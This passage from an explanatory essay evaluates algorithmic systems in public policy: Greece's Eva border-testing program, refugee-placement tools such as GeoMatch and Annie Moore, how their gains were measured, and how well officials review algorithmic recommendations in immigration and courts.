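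The estimated gain from early travel restrictions depends on this lag. The designers compared Greece's grey-listing with a hypothetical policy of grey-listing the same countries nine days later. They used one model to predict prevalence without grey-listing and another to predict arrivals. A week after Greece grey-listed a country, prevalence among travellers from that country was on average 44% lower than predicted. Combined with the 39% fall in arrivals, that would cut infected arrivals by about two-thirds.

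Adding up the nine days for each country gives the peak-season gain of 6.7% mentioned earlier, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The October gain is 6.8% (±0.5). If Eva caught about 600 people, a gain of this size is around 40 people.

The calculation assumes that without Eva, officials would have made the same decisions exactly nine days later. This probably exaggerates the benefit for Poland, which Greece grey-listed on 3 October, because Poland was one of the countries with a one-day lag. But officials relying on poor statistics might also have missed some countries altogether, in which case Eva's contribution was larger than 6.7%.

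### Objections and the designers' replies

None of these comparisons came from an experiment that assigned some travellers to Eva and others to random testing. The people tested may therefore have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show. This is less of a concern than usual in such studies, because a computer chose the travellers from recorded details and then picked at random. The comparison with random testing is considerably stronger than the grey-listing estimate, which relies on models of what would have happened.

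A simple before-and-after comparison would have been worse. According to official figures published by Greek Reporter, Greece carried out 127,900 tests between 1 and 19 July, before the period the designers evaluated, and found 295 infections, or 2.3 per 1,000 tests. Medical Xpress (2020) gives the official total up to 23 August as 723 infections in 360,200 tests. That leaves 428 infections in 232,300 tests after 19 July, or 1.8 per 1,000, so the share of tests that were positive fell as Eva was introduced.

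That does not show that Eva made things worse. Prevalence was changing all summer, and from 28 July travellers from Bulgaria and Romania needed a negative test before arriving. Testing in July was not random either, since Proto Thema (2020) reported that a "smart" algorithm was already choosing whom to test on 1 July.

Raw counts by country are no better. According to GTP's *Greece* (2020), a travel-news report, the largest numbers of infected travellers up to 16 August came from Romania (88), Bulgaria (86) and Serbia (80). Without the number of tests for each country, nobody can tell whether those travellers were more likely to be infected or health workers tested more of them.

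A more serious objection is that the people who built Eva also evaluated it. Kimon Drakopoulos was an unpaid adviser to the Greek government at the time, and five of the other authors sat on its COVID-19 taskforce. They declared these roles in the paper. Four anonymous reviewers commented on a draft, but the Nature editorial excerpted by The Living Library still listed independent verification of Eva's accuracy among the challenges. Obermeyer, an outsider, wrote a very favourable commentary, but he took the designers' figures as given.

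The designers reply that others can check much of the work. They published the code for the allocation program and for the comparisons, along with data on arrivals and tests, totalled by country, port and two-day period. Privacy law protects the full records, but the Greek Ministry of Civil Protection can release them for public-interest health research.

An outsider should be able to redo the main comparison approximately from the public data, because the comparisons treated each country as a single type. But they could not check the regional types or find mistakes that the designers made before adding up the records.

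### Imported infections and transmission

The objection that matters most to the public is that Greece wanted to prevent outbreaks, and finding an infection at the border does not always prevent one inland. Some travellers who tested positive were probably no longer infectious, because a laboratory test can detect traces of the virus for weeks. Others would have infected only the people they were travelling with.

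Greece's tourism minister said in November 2020 that opening to tourists was "not responsible for the second wave" (GTP, 2020). But Greek Reporter, citing experts at the time, put the opening of the borders first among the causes of the rise in infections.

*Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece* (Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared 389 virus genomes from Greece with thousands from around the world and built family trees. If a Greek sample's closest relatives were abroad, the infection had probably been imported. By this measure, imports made up 41% of infections in March, 11.5% from April to June under strict travel restrictions, and 8.8% from July to September, after the borders reopened.

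The share of imported cases stayed low, but their number may have risen. If the sampled shares held for all diagnosed cases, there were about 640 imports in the first period (41% of 1,565) and about 1,400 in the third (8.8% of 15,869). This comparison is crude because Greece was testing roughly ten times as much by the third period. Deaths, which Kostaki and colleagues use to gauge the size of each wave when they assess their sampling, suggest instead that imports fell. The study's data are too limited to show which is right. Its summer sample was only 132 genomes, or 0.8% of cases, and about nine-tenths of all its samples came from the Athens region, with almost none from the islands that tourists visit.

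Kostaki and colleagues attribute the low figure to screening at the border and other public health measures. Their data cannot separate Eva's effect from those of masks, local lockdowns or outdoor dining. Their summer period also began five weeks before the period Eva's designers evaluated. Four of the authors also worked on Eva, so the study is not independent confirmation.

The Greek result differs from what happened elsewhere. *SARS-CoV-2 European resurgence foretold*, a study of ten West European countries, estimates that in many of them more than half of the virus lineages circulating in late summer had arrived since 15 June. The contrast is suggestive at most, because this study counts lineages while the Greek study counts infections, and one imported lineage can cause many local infections.

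Crete is also tempting evidence because it received about half of Greece's tourists in 2020. In *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, Bogogiannidou, Koureas and colleagues (2023) tested leftover blood samples for antibodies from past infection. In December 2020, 2.58% of people in Crete had these antibodies, compared with 10.75% on the mainland.

| People with antibodies | August | September | October | November | December |
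|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crete | 0.03% | 1.22% | 1.41% | 1.45% | 2.58% |
| Mainland | 0.40% | 1.12% | 1.53% | 4.60% | 10.75% |

The December gap looks much less impressive when the figures are broken down by month. In September and October, when any effect of the summer's tourists should have appeared, Crete and the mainland were level. The gap opened in November, when hardly any tourists were arriving and the second wave was spreading on the mainland. The Cretan figures are also shaky because they rest on only 39 positive samples over seven months.

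Eva operated at every port in the country, so this is also not a comparison of places with and without it. Bogogiannidou and colleagues suggest several other reasons for Crete's low rate, including sunshine, outdoor activities and tourists who kept to themselves, and they call for more research. Their senior author also co-authored the Eva paper.

The evidence is consistent with border testing having helped, but none of it measures how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece. Kostaki and colleagues report that each infected person in Greece passed the virus to about 1.1 to 1.2 others that summer. If the 280 or so extra infected travellers Eva detected had been as infectious as residents, and isolation stopped them from infecting anyone, Eva would have prevented around 320 direct infections as a rough upper guess, plus any infections those people would have gone on to cause.

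### Testing a new system

Greece had a few weeks to prepare during an emergency. An authority with more time could collect better evidence in four steps, starting with the step that poses the least risk to travellers.

The first step is to test the system in simulation, where engineers invent travellers whose true prevalence they know or replay old records. They can make infections in one country jump tenfold and count the days until the system detects the change, or delay all the laboratory results by a week. Simulation is good for finding faults in a program, like the one that would have sent Eva's tests to the wrong types of traveller while results were pending. It reveals little about performance at a real border, because the engineers supply the prevalence and the travellers' behaviour.

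Next, the authority runs the system without letting it affect anyone. Each night the system lists the travellers it would test, and staff ignore the list and test at random. At the border in the first example, about 17% of the 1,700 people on the list, or 289 a day, would be tested by chance. After 30 days, staff would have results for about 8,700 listed travellers, with around 46 infections, or 5.3 per 1,000, compared with 2 per 1,000 among travellers as a whole. The difference would show that the system can pick out risky travellers.

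But a silent run only partly tests a system that learns while in use. During the run, the system learns from random tests it did not select, so it cannot neglect a group or create a feedback loop, faults that appear only after it starts selecting the tests itself.

A randomised trial comes third. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) describes a field study that fell well short of one. After earlier work in simulation, the team held 16 free COVID-19 testing events in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021, with an average of 25 tests each. A bandit algorithm chose the sites only in the last two weeks, when it picked four libraries. The study showed that staff could move a testing team to sites that an algorithm suggested. Rayo and colleagues also report that the bandit moved testing towards places with more infections, but four visits are far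 too few to show that. They acknowledge that measuring effectiveness would take a large trial that randomly assigns whole groups, such as sites, to one method or the other.

Greece could have run a simpler trial by randomly splitting arriving households into two groups and giving each group half the tests, with Eva selecting travelers in one and random selection in the other. If the true rates were 2 infections per 1,000 tests with Eva and 1.08 without it, a standard calculation gives about 28,500 tests per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5,400 tests a day, the trial would have taken 11 days, or perhaps two or three weeks allowing for differences between ports. Random testing would have missed about 26 infections that Eva would have caught, which seems a small loss in return for knowing whether a national system works.

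Showing that Eva beat the best of the rules based on public statistics would have been much harder. The expected difference was smaller, so the trial would have needed about 170,000 tests per group and taken nine weeks, longer than the peak season. Measuring the effect on transmission would have been harder still, because infected people in one group mix with people in the other. Officials would have had to randomise whole islands or ports, and Greece had only 40 points of entry, of very different sizes. Refugee placement needs a different kind of trial because the results take months to arrive.

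A trial's results also apply only to the weeks in which it ran. The last step is therefore to keep testing a small random sample of all arrivals, including those the system rates as safe, for as long as it operates. If Greece had set aside 5% of its tests, or 270 a day, it would have found about 16 infections in the random sample over the peak season. The estimate of prevalence would typically be off by about a quarter. That is too imprecise to detect a small decline in performance, but it would show if targeting had stopped working, because targeted tests would no longer find clearly more infections per test than random ones. Officials should decide before launch how small the gap between the two rates must become, and for how long, before they suspend the system, because after launch they will have reasons to explain away a bad month.

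## Assigning refugees to places

Refugee placement is supposed to help the person placed, unlike a border check, which burdens one traveller to protect other people. Many host countries choose the region where a newly accepted refugee will live, usually under quotas based on population. The officials responsible often know little about where a particular family would find work.

Two programs are designed to predict this from the records of earlier refugees. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch, which Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada have piloted. HIAS, an American resettlement agency, has used a program called Annie Moore since 2017.

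### Predicting work and assigning places

Both programs first use a model to estimate each person's chance of finding work in each possible place, based on whether similar people found work there. They then look for the assignment of families to places that gives the highest total predicted employment without exceeding any place's quota.

Switzerland tested a version of GeoMatch with a separate model for each of its 26 cantons (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*). Each model combined many small decision trees to predict what share of the next three years a person would spend in work. Its inputs were gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language.

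The second stage can produce surprising results. Suppose a city and a town have room for one family each, and the model gives these chances of finding work:

| | City | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Family X | 60% | 50% |
| Family Y | 30% | 10% |

Sending X to the city and Y to the town gives an expected 0.7 jobs (0.6 + 0.1). The reverse gives 0.8 (0.5 + 0.3), so the program sends Y to the city, even though X is twice as likely as Y to find work there. If X's chance in the town were 30%, the program would send X to the city and Y to the town. The program gives the city place to the family whose chance of work improves more by being there, and sends the other family to the town, where the model predicts it is less likely to find work than in the city.

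Both programs are retrained systems, and neither learns by trying out assignments. Swiss staff retrained GeoMatch's models about every three months, and HIAS refitted Annie's once a year.

### Saving places for later arrivals

HIAS receives refugees in weekly batches and has to place each batch before it knows who will come next. Annie originally used a greedy method, which made the best assignment for the current batch and ignored later ones. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* why this wastes places. In HIAS's data, many families had their best predicted chance of work in the same location, but some gained much more from it than others. The greedy method filled that location early in the year, partly with families who would have done almost as well elsewhere.

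The replacement method simulates the rest of the year's arrivals, estimates how much employment they would lose if the current family used up a place, and subtracts that loss from the employment the family would gain there. On HIAS's records from 2014 to 2019, this method achieved over 98% of the employment possible for a planner who knew every arrival in advance, while the greedy method achieved under 90%. HIAS now has the new method in Annie.

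These percentages measure only the second stage. Ahani and colleagues treated the predicted chances of work as correct, so the method could score 98% even if the predictions were poor.

A place can also be overloaded long before its yearly quota is full. New arrivals need a caseworker to help with things like school enrolment and finding a job, and several families in the same fortnight can overwhelm a small office. Bansak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement*, add this to the calculation. In simplified form, their method ranks places by:

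score = predicted chance of work − price of a place − penalty for families already waiting

Suppose one office offers a family a 45% chance of work. The assignment method subtracts 10 points for using one of the office's places and another 8 for its queue, which leaves a score of 27. A second office offers a 35% chance, with a deduction of 3 points for the place and none for a queue. It scores 32, so the family goes there.

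The method learns the prices during the year instead of simulating arrivals from old data, which can mislead because arrivals change from year to year. At one office, the share of refugees who had to go there because they had family or friends nearby rose by 55% between 2014 and 2015. While in use, the method learns only how scarce places are, and its predictions about who will find work come from a model trained beforehand. In tests on an American agency's records, its placements had higher predicted employment and shorter queues than the agency's own.

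### Learning by trying assignments

Kasy and Teytelboym (2022), in *Matching with semi-bandits*, designed a system that would learn about employment from its own placements. It uses Thompson sampling, the partly random method that Eva's designers rejected. They sorted refugees into eight types, according to whether the main applicant was of prime working age, was a man or a woman, and spoke English. With 17 locations, this left 136 chances of employment to learn. Each quarter, the program goes through four steps:

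1. It updates its estimates of the 136 chances with the latest results. HIAS records whether people have work 90 days after arrival, so the newest results come from refugees who arrived two quarters earlier.
2. It draws a plausible value for each chance at random, from the range that the evidence supports.
3. It finds the assignment that would produce the most jobs if those values were true, within each location's quota.
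4. Staff place the families accordingly, and their results feed into a later update.

The second step produces the exploration. If 4 out of 10 earlier refugees of one type found work in a town, the program might draw an employment rate of 25% in one quarter and 55% in the next, and a high draw can lead it to send more families there. If the record were 400 out of 1,000, every draw would be close to 40%. Results for one type of refugee in a town also slightly change the estimates for other types there. When the researchers removed this link, the method did much worse, especially in the first years.

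They also proved a limit on the method's regret, which is the employment lost compared with a planner who knew all the true chances from the start. The limit on the average loss per family is:

√( *J* × (ln(*J*/*M*) + 1) / (2 × *T* × *M*) )

*M* is the number of families in each batch, *T* is the number of batches, and *J* is the number of possible family-place pairs. Running the program for four times as long halves the limit. The limit depends on the number of pairs, not on the far larger number of complete assignments, so learning is still feasible when there are many possible assignments.

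The limit, however, is of little practical use at this scale. With about 68 families a quarter, 17 locations and 32 quarters, *J* is 1,156 and the limit comes to about 1. That allows an average loss of 100 percentage points, so the limit rules nothing out. A tighter limit should be possible because many families share the same recorded features, but Kasy and Teytelboym leave that for future work.

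The simulation is more informative. Under HIAS's actual placements, about 40% of refugees had work after 90 days, and perfect knowledge of their chances of finding work would have raised this to about 45%. Thompson sampling raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points, roughly half the possible gain, and the improvement began in the first year. But the simulation assumed fixed chances of finding work, which the researchers had estimated from the same records, while real employment rates changed over the period. Exploration would also burden a real family for much longer than it burdens a traveller waiting for a swab result.

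The closest real experiment tested ways to help refugees find work, but did not decide where they lived. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, by Caria, Gordon, Kasy, Teytelboym and colleagues, reports a trial that offered Syrian refugees and local jobseekers in Jordan a small cash grant, information or psychological support, and compared them with people who got none of these.

The trial divided part of its sample equally between the options, as an ordinary trial would, to keep the estimates reliable. For the rest, it used Thompson sampling, which served participants' own interests by making later participants more likely to get whatever had worked for people like them. The immediate effects were small, although targeting raised employment by about one percentage point, or 20%. After four months, the cash grant had a sizeable effect on Syrians' employment and earnings, so a program that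 learned only from the immediate results would have undervalued the grant.

### Backtests and the winner's curse

The large gains often quoted for refugee matching come from backtests, in which researchers run a matching program on past refugees' records and estimate what would have happened had it assigned them. Apolitical, a website for public servants, reports backtested employment gains of 41% for the United States and 73% for Switzerland.

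Most backtests use a model to predict how people would have done in places they never went to, which creates a problem called the winner's curse. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in each of ten towns, and the model's estimates are typically off by 5 points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 38%. The program picks that town, and the backtest shows a gain of about a quarter, although the true gain is zero.

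In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built artificial data that resembled American refugee placement, except that no assignment could beat a random one. (Hamsa Bastani is also one of Eva's designers.) The standard backtest still reported a gain of around 60%. They also show that a common precaution, evaluating the placements with a second model trained on separate data, can fail because both models may make the same kind of error.

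They sent this criticism to GeoMatch's developers before publishing it, and report that the developers responded with estimates that do not depend on such a model. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) applies inverse propensity weighting to the original American data, which bases the estimates on refugees who happened to go where the program would have sent them. The estimated gains were similar to those first reported.

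This is fairly good evidence that the American figure was not just a result of the winner's curse. But agency staff chose those placements rather than assigning them at random, so any factors they considered that aren't in the records could still distort the estimate.

### The Swiss trial

Switzerland's migration authority, the SEM, ran a randomised trial of GeoMatch from January 2020 to June 2023. The developers published the results in September 2026 and believe the trial is the first randomised test of refugee matching.

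A computer gave each of 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family, an equal chance of getting a recommendation from GeoMatch or a random choice among the cantons that the quotas allowed, which is close to normal Swiss practice. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so GeoMatch could not look better by sending more people to cantons with strong job markets. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew where a recommendation came from, and officers followed 97% of them.

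| Measure | Gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years, all cases (main measure) | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| The same, for people placed in 2022 and 2023 | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| An adult in the family has work after 36 months | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| An adult held one job for at least six months | 5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
| An adult worked at any point in the three years | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

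Without GeoMatch, adults worked for 22.3% of the three years, so the main result is a relative gain of about 10%, or roughly three extra weeks of work per adult. The interval only just excludes zero. The gain was about 17% for people placed in 2022 and 2023 and close to zero for earlier arrivals. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, since models trained on data from before the pandemic were predicting employment during it. They had warned of this in their published analysis plan, but had not planned to compare early and late arrivals, so the 17% is less reliable than the 10%.

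Even 17% is far below the 73% from the Swiss backtest. The two figures measure employment differently, and the trial tested a restricted version of GeoMatch. The register lacked information on education, occupation and knowledge of the local language. Swiss rules also fixed each canton's share of several nationalities, and splitting the quotas in two left the program with fewer places to choose from. The developers call the trial a conservative test for these reasons.

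That is plausible, but under their plan, any gain would be treated as a lower bound on the gain from less restricted versions, while finding no gain would not count against those versions. No result could therefore have been evidence against the fuller system, and its extra benefit remains a prediction.

The trial is good evidence of a modest benefit at low cost. The developers assume a running cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult and value each extra month of work at 1,950 francs in lower benefit payments and higher taxes. On those figures, a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point would cover the running cost, though not the cost of development. The developers analysed their own system, but the employment data came from government registers, and they chose the main measure before receiving the data.

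### The Dutch study

COA, the Dutch agency that accommodates asylum seekers, began a GeoMatch project in 2021 and has been testing its own version. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) worked with journalists at Follow the Money to examine it in *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, using 35 documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They conclude that it risks discrimination and reproduces existing inequalities, and they want COA to reconsider using it.

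Their criticism of the objective is the most convincing part. The Dutch model counts a refugee as a success if they have any job in their first year, even for a single day. COA's stated aim was lasting integration. For a family, the program uses the chance that at least one member finds work:

family's chance = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

Suppose a husband has a 60% chance of work in region A and 50% in region B, while his wife has 10% in A and 25% in B. The formula gives 64% for A and 62.5% for B, so the program favours A. The Swiss version averaged the adults' predictions, which would give 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so it would favour B. The Dutch formula can therefore favour a smaller improvement for the first earner over a larger one for the second, who is often a woman.

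The study also examines charts of how much each piece of information influenced the model in each region. Age, arrival date, nationality, language, sex and marital status ranked well above work experience, even IT experience in the technology hub around Eindhoven. Alajak and colleagues infer that GeoMatch is not really matching skills to jobs, although COA had said it would.

The charts are weaker evidence about placement than they seem. Age could strongly affect someone's chance of work in every region without affecting which region is best for them. Work experience was also split into more than a dozen separate fields, so each one would probably have a small influence even if experience as a whole mattered. The study treats the presence of "male" and absence of "female" in the charts as a sign of bias, but one of the two is enough to record a yes-or-no answer. The system may still be unfair.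 To find out whether nationality or sex affects placement, someone would have to change a refugee's recorded nationality or sex and see whether the recommended region changed.

More troublingly, a footnote in the developers' technical report gives the expected public savings as €5.3 million a year, or €4.5 million without sensitive information such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues see this as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the business case. But about 85% of the savings would remain without that information, which makes using it hard to justify.

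In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, Alajak says that people with fewer opportunities end up in areas where their prospects are already limited. The example of families X and Y shows that this is possible but not inevitable, because the program gives a place to whoever gains most from it. The study relied only on documents, and data on actual placements would be needed to establish whether this happens in the Netherlands.

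The developers do not appear to have replied to the study directly. Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, an undated article about GeoMatch, describes their safeguards. Placement officers can override any recommendation, the team completed several audits before the Dutch pilot, and it regularly checks whether any group is doing worse. However, the audits are reassuring only if they found few problems, and Utrecht University quotes a warning of "a high risk of discrimination" from one of the disclosed reports.

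The Swiss results, published eight months after the Dutch study, only partly answer it. They show that a version of GeoMatch can raise employment, but that version relied almost entirely on the kind of personal characteristics the Dutch critics object to, and it worked under different quotas and a different objective.

### Waiting three years for a result

Eva could use a test result three days after the swab. Feedback for placement systems takes much longer to arrive, and how long depends on the measure of success.

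| System | How it learns | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Annie Moore | Refitted once a year, as of 2022 | Work 90 days after arrival |
| Thompson sampling on HIAS data | Learns while in use, in simulation | Work 90 days after arrival |
| GeoMatch, Netherlands | Trained on past records | Any work in the first year |
| GeoMatch, Switzerland | Retrained about every three months | Share of months in work over three years |

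Retraining often does not solve this. A Swiss model retrained in mid-2021 could use complete three-year records only for people placed by mid-2018, well before the pandemic. The delay would be an even bigger problem for a system that learned by trying assignments. If HIAS had used Thompson sampling with a three-year measure, it would have placed about 800 families before seeing the first result.

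Measuring employment earlier would speed up learning, but could train the system towards the wrong outcome. In the Swiss trial, employment in the two groups was almost the same through the first year and diverged only later. A system that judged placements after 90 days or a year would have found little difference between the groups. The trial also found its clearest gains in lasting jobs, and no clear gain in whether anyone in the family had worked at all, which is close to what the Dutch version maximises. A model trained to raise first-year employment might do so, but the Swiss results don't show that it would also produce lasting jobs.

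### Refugees' preferences

Switzerland does not ask refugees where they want to live, with narrow exceptions for cases such as close family ties and health needs. The employment objective gives weight to living near a cousin only if it helps someone find work.

People can show their preferences by moving, if the law lets them. Switzerland restricts moves between cantons, and only 5.4% of families in the trial's comparison group left their canton within three years. In the Netherlands, about 20% of refugees relocate. The Dutch developers left out of the training data anyone who had moved between regions, because it was unclear which region to credit for a later job. This removes many of the placements that people disliked enough to leave.

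Economists have designed matching methods that start from families' own rankings of places. *Priority Blockers* (2026) tests several of these methods on real data about 329 refugee families and 20 American localities, but it simulates the families' preferences because their real ones were not available. An agency could ask each family to rank a few places, then measure how much predicted employment would fall if it followed the rankings. Until an agency does this, nobody can say whether refugees would accept a lower chance of work to live in a place they preferred.

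### People who lose when the average rises

In Kasy and Teytelboym's simulation, men of working age gained substantially, but households headed by non-English speakers outside the main working ages did worse than under HIAS's actual placements. The program's objective counted only total employment, so nothing in it protected these households.

Bansak and colleagues looked for a similar problem in the Swiss trial by comparing the whole range of outcomes in the two groups. The GeoMatch group did at least as well at almost every level, from people who hardly worked to those who worked most. They argue that a refugee who did not know their own circumstances would therefore have reason to prefer GeoMatch.

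But this comparison cannot show that no refugee was worse off under GeoMatch. Suppose one refugee would work for 10 months under the lottery and 22 under GeoMatch, while another would work for 20 months under the lottery and 12 under GeoMatch. The lower figure rises from 10 to 12 and the higher from 20 to 22, but the second refugee loses eight months of work.

The argument from not knowing one's circumstances is good when nobody can predict who will lose, since nobody had a claim to the canton a lottery would have given them. It is much weaker when officials can tell in advance that, say, older women who do not speak the language will tend to lose. An agency could then require that no such group's predicted employment fall below its level under the old system, and accept a smaller total gain. It would still have to check actual employment, because the model's predictions may be wrong.

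## Keeping officials in charge

Authorities often defend a system by pointing out that an official reviews its recommendations and can reject them. This review protects people only if the official can recognise a wrong recommendation and is willing to act on it. In the Swiss trial, placement officers could reject any recommendation, and they followed 97% of them. About half came from a lottery, so the officers must have accepted at least about 94% of the random ones. They weren't necessarily careless, since random placement was close to normal practice, but their agreement is not evidence that the recommendations were good.

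### What Greece left to the program

Greece let Eva's program choose which households to test, and nobody approved the list before it went to the ports. Officials kept the decision to grey-list a country, which meant requiring a negative test from everyone arriving from there. The COVID-19 taskforce discussed candidate countries identified from Eva's estimates, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the result.

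| | Testing a household | Grey-listing a country |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | About 5,400 tests a day | Ten countries all summer |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Days, with a week's notice to travellers |
| Who decided | The program | Officials, on Eva's recommendation |
| Usual effect | A day or two of isolation | About 39% fewer arrivals from the country |
| How anyone learned whether it was right | A laboratory result within two days | A model of what would have happened otherwise |

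Spending one minute on each test would have taken an official 90 hours a day. The official could also have added little, because the program picked at random among travellers of the same type and the official would have had no information beyond the same form.

A large number of decisions isn't enough to justify automating them. Immigration authorities make thousands of detention decisions, but a mistake can keep someone locked up for weeks, and detention prevents authorities from seeing the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Eva's tests were a good candidate for automation because they were numerous, each had a small, brief effect, and the results came quickly.

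Grey-listing involved considerations that Eva's objective left out, such as tourist income and relations with other governments. Bastani and colleagues call these travel rules "diplomatically sensitive". A minister can also answer to parliament for ten decisions in a way that nobody could for 5,400 decisions a day.

Officials were slow to reverse these decisions, however. According to Bastani and colleagues, only the Netherlands came off the grey list before Eva stopped running. Infections were rising in much of Europe that autumn, so keeping the other nine countries on the list may have been right. But officials could not tell from Eva's estimates, because travellers from listed countries arrived with negative tests. A low estimate could mean either that the danger had passed or that the testing requirement was working.

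### Estimates that officials could follow

Greek officials also used Eva's estimates to direct contact tracers and adjust social distancing rules. Epidemiologists on the taskforce checked the estimates each day, and if one jumped, they had to work out whether infections had risen or the model was wrong. When nobody can trace how a model reached its figure, officials can only trust it or ignore it.

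To show the danger, Eva's designers trained a model on two weeks of Eva's test results to predict infection from country, age group and gender. The model was gradient-boosted, meaning that it added up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The designers then added one invented traveller from "country A" who had tested positive to the data, retrained the model, and compared its average estimate for each country before and after.

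The changes ranged from a fall of 81% to a rise of 504%. The country with the largest fall had started above 3%, and talks about grey-listing typically began at 0.5%. An 81% fall takes 3% down to about 0.6%, close to that threshold, so one infected traveller from elsewhere could have removed most of the apparent case for restrictions.

Bastani and colleagues don't describe a control run in which they retrained the model on unchanged data. Gradient boosting often uses random samples of the data, so two runs can differ even on the same data, and the extra case may not have caused the whole swing. That would hardly make the model more suitable, since officials would then have seen large changes even when the data stayed the same. But a more cautious version of the model might have been steadier, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this model than against complex models in general.

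The designers wanted a property they call perturbation monotonicity. If they add one positive result and no negative ones to the data, no group's estimate should fall:

estimate for group *k* with the extra positive ≥ estimate for group *k* without it, for every *k*

The simplest estimate, positives divided by tests, always has this property, because a positive from country A raises A's rate and doesn't change other countries' rates. But it was too inaccurate for countries with few travellers. Eva's designers proved the property for their own method only for the limit where the number of groups approaches infinity.

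Eva usually covered about 170 countries, and the property can fail with that many. Suppose the overall rate is 2 in 1,000 and the prior strength, which sets how strongly the method pulls each country's estimate towards that rate, is 300. A small country with 1 positive in 50 tests then records another positive. Countries now seem to differ more, so the formula lowers the prior strength to about 195. A second country, with no positives in 1,000 tests, is therefore pulled less towards the overall rate, and its estimate drops from 0.46 to 0.34 per 1,000.

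That is a fall of a quarter, caused by an infection in an unrelated country. It would have mattered little in practice, because the second country was already at the bottom of the ranking and a statistician could explain the change from a single formula. The property also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that always rated every country at 2 in 1,000 would satisfy it.

### Whether reviewers correct errors

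Much of the research on officials and algorithmic advice comes from criminal courts, where judges see defendants' risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In a laboratory study, advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. The figures are compatible because a recommendation can match what a judge would have decided anyway. To measure influence, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the advice.

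In another laboratory study that made that comparison, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. So, on average, departing from the advice made their predictions worse.

Averages hide large differences between reviewers. The review describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted those judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse, which suggests that the better judges consistently used facts that the tool lacked. In a study of sentencing, however, race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, and was associated with longer sentences for black people. Letting officials reject recommendations can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it.

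A field experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency gives more support to officials' judgement. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. They also randomised, case by case, whether the analyst saw a suggested completion date. Replacing managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while showing suggested dates raised it by about 4.

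The managers seem to have had useful knowledge about matching cases that the algorithm lacked. But they made the assignments themselves, so the experiment supports leaving a decision with people who have local knowledge. It doesn't test whether they would have caught an algorithm's mistakes. A case finished on time may also have been decided incorrectly.

Some errors in border work are hard for anyone to see. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes a test using morphed passport photos, which blend two faces so that both people can use the document. Border guards judged whether each document photo was genuine by comparing it with a trusted live image. They were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Specialists in comparing faces reached 72.6%, and seeing more morphed photos during the experiment helped only slightly. If a machine wrongly cleared such a photo,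 an ordinary guard's second look would be a weak safeguard.

None of these studies tested how officials review a system that learns while in use. A caseworker who spends months with a fixed tool can find out which cases it tends to get wrong. If the system changes daily, that knowledge may go out of date without the caseworker noticing.

### Pressure to agree

Supervisors can also overrule the officials who review a tool's recommendations. In one study that Hausman cites, criminal judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. US immigration officers, who lack judges' independence and answer to supervisors, almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. After their tool stopped recommending release in 2017, officers departed from it slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule those who chose release.

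The pattern was similar in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. The homeland security department's inspector general found that ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3% (HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises the audit). In a sample of 266 of those releases, 71% lacked a sufficient written justification.

That is a failure of record-keeping, especially because 328 of those released had a high public-safety rating. But the sample covered only releases, so it could not show whether officers had good reasons for the other 327,724 decisions, in which they followed the tool. If auditors ask for reasons only when officials disagree with a tool, agreeing becomes safer for their careers.

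Reviewers' disagreements can also change the tool itself. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019) analysed 1.4 million ICE detention cases from 2012 to 2016. The published version reports that the wider the gap between how often officials disagreed with low-risk ratings and how often they disagreed with high-risk ones, the more punitive the next version of the scoring rules became. The working paper also found that officers became more punitive in the days after their union endorsed Donald Trump.

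### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK's IPIC tool applies fixed rules to suggest the next immigration case for staff to consider. According to its account in the ICO notice, the Home Office encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also says that accepting a recommendation doesn't start any action against a person, because staff must first enter it in the main casework system, and that the tool makes no recommendation on whether to grant an application or bail.

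Privacy International obtained manuals for the tool and found that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop staff with heavy caseloads from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

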